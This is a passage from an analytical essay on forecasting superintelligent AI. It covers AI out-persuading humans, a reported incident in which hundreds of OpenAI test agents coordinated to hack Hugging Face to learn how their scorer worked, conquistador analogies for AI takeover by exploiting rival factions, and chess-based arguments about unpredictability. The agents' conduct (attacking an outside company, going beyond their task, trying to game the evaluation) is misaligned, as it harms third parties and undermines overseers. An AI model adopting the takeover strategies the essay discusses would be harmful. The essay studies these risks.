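An AI can also use familiar methods better than any human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The preprint comes mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

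In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and it beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In later experiments, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on political opinions and had more than three times their effect on real donations to Save the Children.

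Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by bringing back 43 of the debaters and letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and read what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI normally wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached group fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points.

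The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Groups that made more such claims, whether human or AI, persuaded more people, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. At least on political opinions, the above-human results seem to have come from using a familiar method at a rate no human could match. Competitive debaters also train to present a lot of evidence quickly. A forecaster who asked how a skilled human would persuade people could have identified the method but would have underestimated how well it worked.

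This is weaker evidence that AI has no unfamiliar ways to persuade, because the researchers had told it to rely on information. They also did not repeat the slowed-down test with donations, so the AI's success with donations may have another explanation. Its power to persuade was also limited. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

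### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

AI systems can have an advantage in numbers as well as in speed. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model, working through a long task by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

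OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks, 30 to 40 per cent according to the test's creators, could not be solved in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

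The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with more time left, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Other agents passed on parts of these. The agents named owners for shared projects and adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. At least two invented personal mailboxes, apparently independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. The arrangements did not always work. One agent went ahead with a risky proposal after it gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and received no reply.

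The agents mainly seem to have wanted to know how the test's scorer worked. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how it did this. METR had an AI sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it. Many were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not checking transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

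Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One decided not to take part. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from them. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

METR's account of the agents' reasoning calls for some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have AI read most of them, and they did not have time to check the sorting of motives in detail. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view, so they may have exaggerated how well the agents cooperated. The agents wrote about altruism, fairness and gut feelings, and reacted to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!" A system trained on human text would probably use such words whatever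 was driving its behaviour.

### How much a human-based forecast would have predicted

A forecaster who had imagined a crowd of clever students sitting an exam with impossible questions would have got a fair amount right. Such students look for ways to cheat, swap notes if they can, and usually somebody takes charge. She might also have foreseen the vetoes and the quarrels over who owned what, since the agents had learned from text full of human organisations. Even the needless attack has human parallels, because people also go to great lengths over rules they have misunderstood.

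She would probably have misjudged how many agents would take part and what they would be willing to do. Students who cheat seldom break into an outside company to find out how the examiner marks. Human conspirators usually need pay, threats or long persuasion, and some hang back while others take the risks. People sometimes sacrifice themselves for a cause, but rarely to help strangers they met that day pass a test. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it, and METR did not notice any free-riding on the work of others.

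She would also have struggled to guess the motive. In stories, rogue AIs usually want freedom, power or revenge, and hackers want money. Curiosity about a marking scheme would have seemed too trivial to explain a crime on this scale.

Instrumental convergence fits some of the agents' behaviour. The theory predicts that agents will seek things that are useful for many purposes, and 66 of the 100 agents whose motives METR had sorted showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog on which one of the investigators discussed the incident, similarly suggested that the system was trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. But it would have been hard to predict the attack on Hugging Face from this explanation, and it does not account for the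 sacrifices. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had no reason to fail for the sake of the others. Some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but others took risks that could only benefit the group.

Training may explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so this explanation remains a possibility. If it is right, predicting the behaviour would have required knowing how OpenAI trained its models, and imagining what a human or an ideally rational agent would do would not have been enough.

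### From present systems to a superintelligence

None of these systems was close to being a superintelligence. The agents at OpenAI based an elaborate plan on a false belief about their test, and they confidently predicted computer restarts from patterns that did not exist. A planner of limited ability has to rely on plans it has already seen, because it is hard to work out a new one and know that it will succeed. A more capable planner could compare many more possibilities and test them against a better understanding of the world. It might still choose a human plan, but only if that plan compared well with the alternatives. Judging by present systems therefore probably leads us to expect a superintelligence's plans to be more like human plans than they would be.

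The plans people get to study are also a biased sample. The investigators could reconstruct the July attack because the agents wrote in something close to English and left their messages behind. METR conceded that sufficiently successful tampering with the transcripts might have been undetectable, although it found no sign of this and thought it unlikely. People can only analyse schemes they notice and understand, and these tend to be ones a human might have devised. The sample is likely to become less representative as planners become more capable.

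The 2024 wargame is weak evidence that newer models plan less like humans. The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions and the newest on the fewest, but these were three models from one company doing an imitation task, and failing to find a difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts on 16 actions does not prove they were alike. Payne's much newer models reasoned fluently in the language of human strategy. A superintelligence might also come from a different kind of training, perhaps with little human text, in which case we would lack even the initial reason to expect human-like planning.

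A forecaster who extrapolates from today's systems will probably overestimate the chance that a superintelligence would use familiar methods rather than unfamiliar ones. She will also tend to underestimate how much familiar methods could achieve, since even a method that any debater knows became more effective when the AI used it at full speed. The difference could be much larger with hundreds of copies sharing their discoveries.

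The wooden discussions that models produced in 2024 are no reason to think that a superintelligence would be bad at imitating people. It could probably imitate a particular person far better than those models did, while its own planning resembled a person's less. Human-sounding reasoning would then be even weaker evidence than it is now that a system makes choices as humans do.

Payne's models never made a concession, but a more capable system might be more willing to compromise than they were, or more aggressive, depending on the goals it acquired in training.

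## Using historical conquests as evidence

Because no AI has ever taken over a country, forecasters often cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of a small group of people who did. A few hundred conquistadors took on the two largest empires in the Americas and ended up ruling them. Daniel Kokotajlo set out the comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He cautioned that he was not a historian and that a few cases could be suggestive but could not prove anything about AI.

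Kokotajlo was answering a claim he had heard from several people, that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. On this view, a conqueror would have to start with that much power or grow much faster than the rest of the world, so an AI that started in one laboratory with very little money would need almost godlike abilities. In one version of the argument, China can do far more than any individual and still cannot rule the world, so an AI only somewhat more capable than the best human would seem to have no chance.

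### Cortés and his 500 men

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He destroyed his ships so nobody could retreat, then set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. On the way he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily. Cortés took him hostage and ruled the city through him.

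The expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's soon landed to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the new arrivals in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. Meanwhile the men he had left behind massacred some nobles at a festival, and the city's people began to rebel. Cortés returned, and the Aztecs besieged him and his men in the city. In the summer of 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out overnight, with heavy losses.

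The Spaniards took shelter in the city of Tlaxcala, made an alliance with its people and started a general uprising, while smallpox spread through the country. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats.

By these figures, only about one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. The attacking army may have been anywhere from a quarter to more than twice the size of the Aztec one. So the famous mismatch of 500 men against an empire of millions describes only the start of the war. In two years, the force fighting alongside Cortés had grown at least 160-fold.

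The case therefore answers one half of the claim better than the other. Cortés plainly did not begin with more power than his enemies, but he did gain power much faster than they did, which the claim allows for. Its supporters were thinking of an AI that rapidly improves itself, whereas Cortés grew stronger by getting other people to fight for him. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror offers people a better leader to rally around than his rivals do, wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next battle, so he never has to defeat everyone at once.

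### Pizarro, Afonso and the choice of cases

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Its emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother when Pizarro approached him with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him captive. Pizarro gave orders through him for months, killed him, and then joined forces with some Inca generals to take the capital. A later puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital. The Spaniards did not fully control the region until 1572.

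In 1506, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade. He had taken them by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did, and he did not benefit from plague or civil war. But he wanted only the ports, not whole empires.

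Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro as the most extreme examples. He predicted that something similar must have happened elsewhere at about that time, searched for 20 minutes and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He offered this as part of his answer to the charge of cherry-picking. Luck or genius might explain any one of history's great conquerors, but three from the same small region within a few decades suggested a common cause. The prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for another success, so he could not have learned from the search how many similar ventures had failed.

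Kokotajlo attributed the conquistadors' success to two causes. They had better technology than their enemies, though not overwhelmingly better, and they were more skilled at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left.

Some readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the conquerors' technological advantage. One quoted a military historian who put Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in technology. At the talk, someone asked whether armour that Aztec weapons could not pierce amounted to a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards had swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that their enemies had come close to wiping them out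 several times. If the historian is right, these conquests are poor evidence that a small advantage is enough for a takeover.

### Disease and disorder

Matthew Barnett made the most serious objection in the replies, arguing that the conquistadors succeeded mostly because of smallpox and other Old World diseases. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans made few conquests until the late nineteenth century.

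Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that Cortés had captured the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He also argued that if the conquistadors defeated an opponent 10,000 times their size, and disease had cut that opponent's strength by 90 per cent, they still defeated the equivalent of one 1,000 times their size, which is almost as surprising. Barnett did not accept that strength falls in proportion to population, because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its commanders and its ability to organise, so it may be far more than ten times weaker.

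Kokotajlo partly conceded, adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He thought such times were common enough that the caveat weakened the conclusion only slightly. Later, after reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

Before he began this reading, he recorded what he expected to find in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 per cent confident he would conclude that Cortés had a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he put the chance at "definitely >10% and possibly >50%", because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived and the massacre that provoked the revolt could have been avoided. He also recorded results that did not support his case. The Aztecs had gathered much better intelligence than he expected,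 and he could not tell whether they had been worse at diplomacy.

Still, he was grading his own predictions, and some of them were vague. He had also given a 60 per cent chance to finding evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control after the conquest. He scored this as probably wrong but admitted he might have forgotten to look. This was one of the most important things to check, because a takeover has to last.

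His case against the caveat is fairly good for Mexico but weaker for Peru, since even his prediction about Pizarro, which he judged correct, assumed a bloody civil war. Both cases would fit the narrower caveat that a small force can conquer a large society if that society is already divided.

### The allies' war

The first book Kokotajlo read was William Prescott's history of the two conquests, published in the 1840s. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books by historians, most of whom are trying to move away from Prescott's account. Dyck writes that for much of the past five centuries scholars have asked how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires. He calls this question, which is nearly the same as Kokotajlo's, misleading.

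Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that black and native allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors. Native people saw the conquest as a civil war of their own, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets even the term "native allies", because it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards. The historian Stefan Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans joined because the Spaniards were useful to them, and some of the Aztecs' former subjects lived better for a while.

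On this account, Cortés needed less cunning than Kokotajlo supposed, because powerful people already wanted what he was offering. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans had about as good a claim to victory as he did. They lost out later, when the Spaniards broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region.

Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look less like humans fighting robots than like humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them. The side with advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would somehow be in charge. The historians' account of the conquests makes this easier to imagine, because the AI would not need to fool its allies about everything. Each ally could have a sensible reason to accept the AI's help against a rival and still be worse off once the rival was gone.

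Historians also dispute how much the Spaniards had won. Restall argues that the conquest was still incomplete at the end of the sixteenth century. One reader told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards had toppled two new and unpopular empires with local help, and that most people remained outside their control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that what mattered was when the conquered lost their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences came a century later. That is the right test for a takeover, but it is hard to apply. Manco Inca's revolt failed, and nobody can be sure whether a better-timed one would have succeeded.

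### Counting the failures

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a similar new case. If Kokotajlo's three conquests were the whole reference class, the success rate would be an absurd 100 per cent. When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same fate.

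Dyck's review includes two more failures. Pedro de Alvarado led an expedition across the snowbound Andes in 1534–35 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the native people he had brought with him died in the cold, and another conquistador got there before him. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 but had lost it by 1556. The table is based on the assumption that Kokotajlo's guess did not already include these two failures.

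| Cases counted | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, plus the failed parties Kokotajlo guessed at | 3 | 6 to 12 | 20% to 33% |
| The same, plus Alvarado and the Welsers | 3 | 8 to 14 | 18% to 27% |
| The Americas only, so without Afonso | 2 | 8 to 14 | 13% to 20% |
| Only Cortés, Pizarro and Alvarado, who reached Aztec or Inca lands | 2 | 1 | 67% |

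Kokotajlo would have some reason to prefer the last row, because a party that starved in the wilderness never tested whether a small force could defeat an empire, and Alvarado lost out to a rival Spaniard, not to the Incas. But a forecaster who wants to know how often such expeditions end in conquest should include those whose members starved. The cases are also not independent, because Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out.

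Even a low success rate would be little comfort to the defenders if the attempts kept coming. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 80 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failure could alert the defenders or teach the next attacker something. None of these rates is an estimate for AI, because there is no reason to assume that a superintelligence would succeed as often as conquistadors did.

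### What carries over to an AI

An AI could exploit divisions as the Spanish did. It would need rival groups and something to offer them, and it could offer governments and companies a lot. But divisions do not always help the attacker. In the discussion under *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, one reader pointed out that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs or Incas and had no single emperor to capture.

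The losing side may also misjudge its opponent. The Aztecs watched Cortés closely from the time he landed, but they did not understand what cannons, boats and cavalry could do until they had lost battles to them. The Incas had heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs. They let Pizarro through their defences, came to meet him unarmed, and kept obeying their emperor after his capture. People might likewise keep detailed records of everything an AI did and still misjudge what it could do. This claim is weaker than saying that people cannot foresee the inventions of a later century, because the Spaniards' weapons already existed.

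The physical side of the comparison is much less useful. Cortés's men could live on food from their allies, but an AI would need computers and electricity. The people it was trying to overpower would probably control these at first and could shut it down by cutting the power, whereas the Aztecs had no comparable way to stop Cortés's men. But an AI could replace a lost copy of itself with an identical one, which Cortés could not do when a captain died.

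The conquistadors wanted wealth and position, so they needed living people to work for them and pay tribute. Their treatment of the people they conquered therefore doesn't show what an AI would do with humanity. Cortés also knew very little about Mexico when he invaded, whereas an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about its opponents from the start.

Most importantly, the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they fought. They had better equipment and more experience, and their opponents could catch up. Dyck mentions Incas who captured horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. He concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over a world, but suggests that "perhaps" greater intelligence would bring the same benefits. That is plausible, but the conquests provide no test of it. Handicap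 games, in which a stronger player starts with fewer pieces, are better evidence here because the players differ in ability and the games can be repeated.

### What a conquest can refute

Historical conquests are most useful for refuting claims that something is impossible. If a critic argues that an AI must fail because it would start with a tiny share of the world's power, Cortés's conquest is a counterexample to the principle behind the argument. It doesn't matter that Kokotajlo picked his cases, because a principle that allows no exceptions has to hold in those cases too. The critic could still give another reason the AI would fail, such as that people could cut off its electricity, which Cortés's conquest doesn't address.

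Historical conquests can't establish the probability of an AI takeover on their own, and how much they should change a forecast depends on what the forecast was based on. Someone who thought takeover almost impossible only because the AI would start small needs another reason for thinking so or a higher estimate, but anyone who already accepted that small forces sometimes win has learned very little. The conquests also give no evidence about whether an AI would try to take over, because every conquistador in the sample had already decided to conquer. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay that uses the same analogy, acknowledges that it assumes AIs whose goals have gone wrong, which might not happen.

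Historical conquests also do not show which methods an AI would use. Cortés and Pizarro both captured an emperor, but a forecaster who therefore expects an AI to take a president hostage is again imagining a human in its place. Kokotajlo avoided this mistake when someone at his talk asked which technologies a would-be conqueror should concentrate on. He began by saying that an AI takeover would mostly not be military.

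## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a well-known science fiction writer, was in his last year of high school and wanted to write about the first man to have his mind linked directly to a computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls describing the plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the chimpanzee that scientists used to test the equipment. So he wrote "Bookworm, Run!" about the chimpanzee, and planned to write "the important story", with a human hero, once he was famous.

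John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!". When Vinge later tried to write something like a sequel, Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work on how to make advanced AI do what people intend, opens its entry *Vingean uncertainty* with Vinge's account of the letter.

Vinge could write about Norman, the chimpanzee, because the computer made Norman only as intelligent as a high-school student could imagine being. Norman reads *Tarzan of the Apes*, packs a typewriter and tries to escape in a light plane. A person with the same help would see solutions that Vinge could not, because Vinge would have had to be as clever as his character to work them out.

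Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The restriction to complicated domains matters because a superintelligence could not play noughts and crosses any better than a careful child.

Vinge himself went further, saying in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, *Vernor Vinge*, that the world after the creation of superhuman minds would be "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said that Mark Twain would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two if someone explained it, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. If people are in the goldfish's position, there is little point in forecasting what a superintelligence would do. But Vinge also compared the situation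 to a black hole, from which outsiders can still get a few kinds of information.

Vingean uncertainty is named after Vernor Vinge, but accepting it means rejecting the goldfish view. When an agent is more capable, a forecaster can be less sure of its next action and still be more sure of the result.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. To build a machine that could beat Kasparov, they had to give up the ability to predict its every move. They still knew it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to choose moves.

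Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how odd this position is. Suppose a club player plays Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. His forecasts can be well calibrated even if he knows almost nothing. If there are 20 legal moves, he can give each one 5 per cent, and because Deep Blue will play exactly one of them, the moves he rates at 5 per cent will happen 5 per cent of the time. If he knows some chess, he can give higher probabilities to moves that look strong and very low ones to apparent blunders.

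He then plays RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. If he would have given a knight move a 30 per cent chance, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time. His forecast for the next move is therefore the same against either program, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose that on every turn he assigns a total probability of 2 per cent to moves he considers disastrous, and that he is usually right about them. In a game of 40 moves, the chance that RandomBlue makes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55 per cent. Deep Blue makes such a move only when its search has rated it above every other move, so when he forecasts Deep Blue's play, the 2 per cent is roughly the chance that he has misjudged a good move.

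This is why a surprising move is bad news for Kasparov if Deep Blue plays it, but good news if RandomBlue does. When Deep Blue plays a move he thought unlikely, he learns that it rated that move above every alternative, including the one he expected. Even if it found a fault in the expected move, the move it chose is probably much better than he thought, and he should now expect the rest of the game to go worse for him. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad move by chance, and he can expect to win sooner. Deep Blue surprised Kasparov by offering him a pawn in 1996, and he went on to lose that game.

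A forecast for every move can leave out much about the result, even though a game consists of nothing but moves. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, this is because no human or machine can see everything that follows from each move, although the rules of chess settle it. A stronger player sees more of it, so the weaker one learns something new about the game from each move that surprises him. The better he is at forecasting the stronger player's moves, the less he has to learn. If he could always name Deep Blue's move with certainty, RandomBlue would play exactly as Deep Blue does.

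A reader in the online discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way, though they are not intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but anyone can predict that a long series will be about half heads. The reader is right that predictable totals made of unpredictable steps are not a sign of intelligence. But the forecast for a series of coin tosses follows from the forecasts for the individual tosses. If the club player combined his move forecasts that way, he would predict the right result for RandomBlue and the wrong one for Deep Blue.

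The thought experiment is also simpler than a real takeover because the club player can list every legal move, while people facing a superintelligence might be unable to list its effective options. This condition, known as cognitive uncontainability, would prevent them from writing a complete forecast of even its next step.

Treating surprises as bad news is a mistake if the opponent is less able than one thinks. The club player cannot tell from a single odd move which program he is facing, because he thought both equally likely to play it. He has to see what it leads to. A forecaster who is already convinced that an AI is brilliant can explain away any blunder as part of a deep plan. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was surprising, but it came from a mistake about their test. In 1997, Kasparov lost a game he could have drawn because he trusted the machine.

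### Ratings and lines of play

An observer can believe that one chess player is better than another even if he would predict the same next move from both. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, now on the Read the Sequences website, explains what such a belief means. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. He is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and his guess for either man would be the best move he could find himself. He believes Kasparov is better in the sense that he gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

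Chess players express such beliefs in numbers. Each player has an Elo rating, which rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If *D* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10<sup>−200/400</sup> is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76.

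| Rating gap (*D*) | 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup> | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so a score of 0.76 is not necessarily a 76 per cent chance of winning. A player who won 60 games out of 100, drew 32 and lost 8 would also average 0.76. But a player with an expected score of 0.99 would lose at most one game in a hundred on average.

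The formula doesn't use the position on the board, so a forecaster can apply it without knowing how the game will open. Suppose she also tries to predict the stronger player's moves. If the game lasts 40 moves and she has an independent 50 per cent chance of guessing each one, her chance of guessing them all is (½)<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. Even with a 90 per cent chance on each move, she would guess them all only about once in 68 attempts. So she can be 99 per cent sure that the stronger player will not lose and still be almost certain that at least one of the moves she predicts will be wrong.

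A step-by-step takeover story is a line of play in this sense. Each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely to come true. The story may be wrong about the third step without the result changing, because a stronger player can make a different attack from the one expected.

The formula is less trustworthy for very large rating gaps. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives the chess program Stockfish 14 an estimated rating of 3549 and puts titotal's own chance of beating it at 1 in 1.3 million, which is what the formula gives for a gap of about 2,450 points. But titotal thinks the real chance is probably much lower, and close to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

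Nobody can supply a value of *D* for a contest between humanity and a superintelligence. Ratings come from large numbers of games played under fixed rules, and no superintelligence has ever competed with humanity at anything. The table shows that a forecaster can be confident of a result while knowing nothing about the moves, but chess ratings provide no basis for saying that an AI takeover would succeed 99 times in 100.

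### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals.

He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

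Yampolskiy's argument relies on the step from predicting a decision to being able to make it. Predicting something doesn't usually give someone the power to bring it about. Nottingham, another blogger, suggested in rough notes, since replaced, that anyone who can predict a thing confidently should understand it well enough to change it. A reader replied that he could confidently predict tomorrow's sunrise. Chess moves are different, since anyone who can predict Deep Blue's move can also play it. Yampolskiy's step is therefore sound for chess moves, but the person predicting them may have had help, so it doesn't follow that he is as smart as Deep Blue.

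A reader of Arbital pointed out that a person could in principle do Deep Blue's calculations by hand. At its 1997 speed, the machine examined 36 billion positions in three minutes, and a person checking one every second, day and night, would need more than 1,100 years to do the same. A quicker way is to run a second copy of the program with the same settings and read off its move. Arbital's statement of the principle allows for this by covering only prediction "without machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof contains no such limit. With a superintelligence, the copy would have to face the same circumstances as the original, and the forecaster would have to rely on one superintelligence for information about another, but the proof does not show that this is impossible.

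*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* came after *Unpredictability of AI* and describes earlier arguments as brief and rather informal. Its proof rests on world models, meaning what an agent has learned about how its surroundings work. More intelligent agents have better world models, so a weaker agent that tried to predict a stronger one would have to reproduce the better model using its own worse one, which is supposed to be a contradiction. The paper also considers whether the weaker agent could compensate with a simpler or faster model. It finds this conceivable but implausible, because more intelligent agents will usually have been under more pressure to be efficient, and because artificial neural networks already work much faster than people.

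This version has the advantage of applying by degrees, since prediction gets harder as AI improves, even before it becomes superintelligent. But predicting an action seldom requires knowing the agent's whole model of the world. A passenger can predict that a taxi driver will stop at a red light without knowing the streets as well as the driver does. An agent with a better model overall also may not have a better model of everything.

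Yampolskiy's conclusion also applies only to predicting every action. The journal version of his paper is subtitled *On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent* (Yampolskiy, 2020). A person who predicted one decision in three still could not act like the superintelligence, so no contradiction would arise. Even a beginner can often predict that a grandmaster whose queen has just been taken will take a queen back. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than random guessing, and claims only that their accuracy has a limit.

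The proof doesn't apply to results. Yampolskiy writes that Deep Blue's developers could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did". He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied physical processes so complex that the only way to find out their exact course is to let them run. They found that they could predict some of these processes on a larger scale by ignoring the small details.

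Yampolskiy concludes that the unpredictability of AI rules out AI that is 100 per cent safe. He may be right, but his proof does not establish it. To be sure an AI is safe, people need to know that none of its actions will end in disaster, and they might be able to learn this without knowing what the actions will be. He quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who suggest that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Nobody has yet done this for an advanced AI, which is a better reason than the proof to doubt that AI can be completely safe.

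### Aim, advantage and position

Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence* was a drive to the airport through a city he did not know, with a local friend at the wheel. He could not predict each turn, but he was confident that they would arrive. For that, he needed to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, could plan well enough to get there, and knew the city. It also has to be possible to reach the airport in time. If they set off ten minutes before the plane leaves, or a flood has closed the only bridge, they will miss the flight no matter how well the friend drives.

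To predict the result without predicting the moves, a forecaster needs to know the agent's aim and needs evidence that it has a real advantage in the domain of the contest. The agent must also be able to win from its current position. These conditions are easy to meet in chess because the rules define winning, ratings measure the advantage, and both sides start with the same pieces. Someone who says that a superintelligence would take over as surely as Stockfish would win at chess has to argue for each condition separately.

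The AI's aim is the hardest to establish. Strictly, a forecaster can conclude only that a sufficiently capable agent will get what it wants. If a superintelligence wanted people to flourish, she could use the same reasoning to predict that they would. She can predict a takeover only if the AI wants or needs control over humanity.

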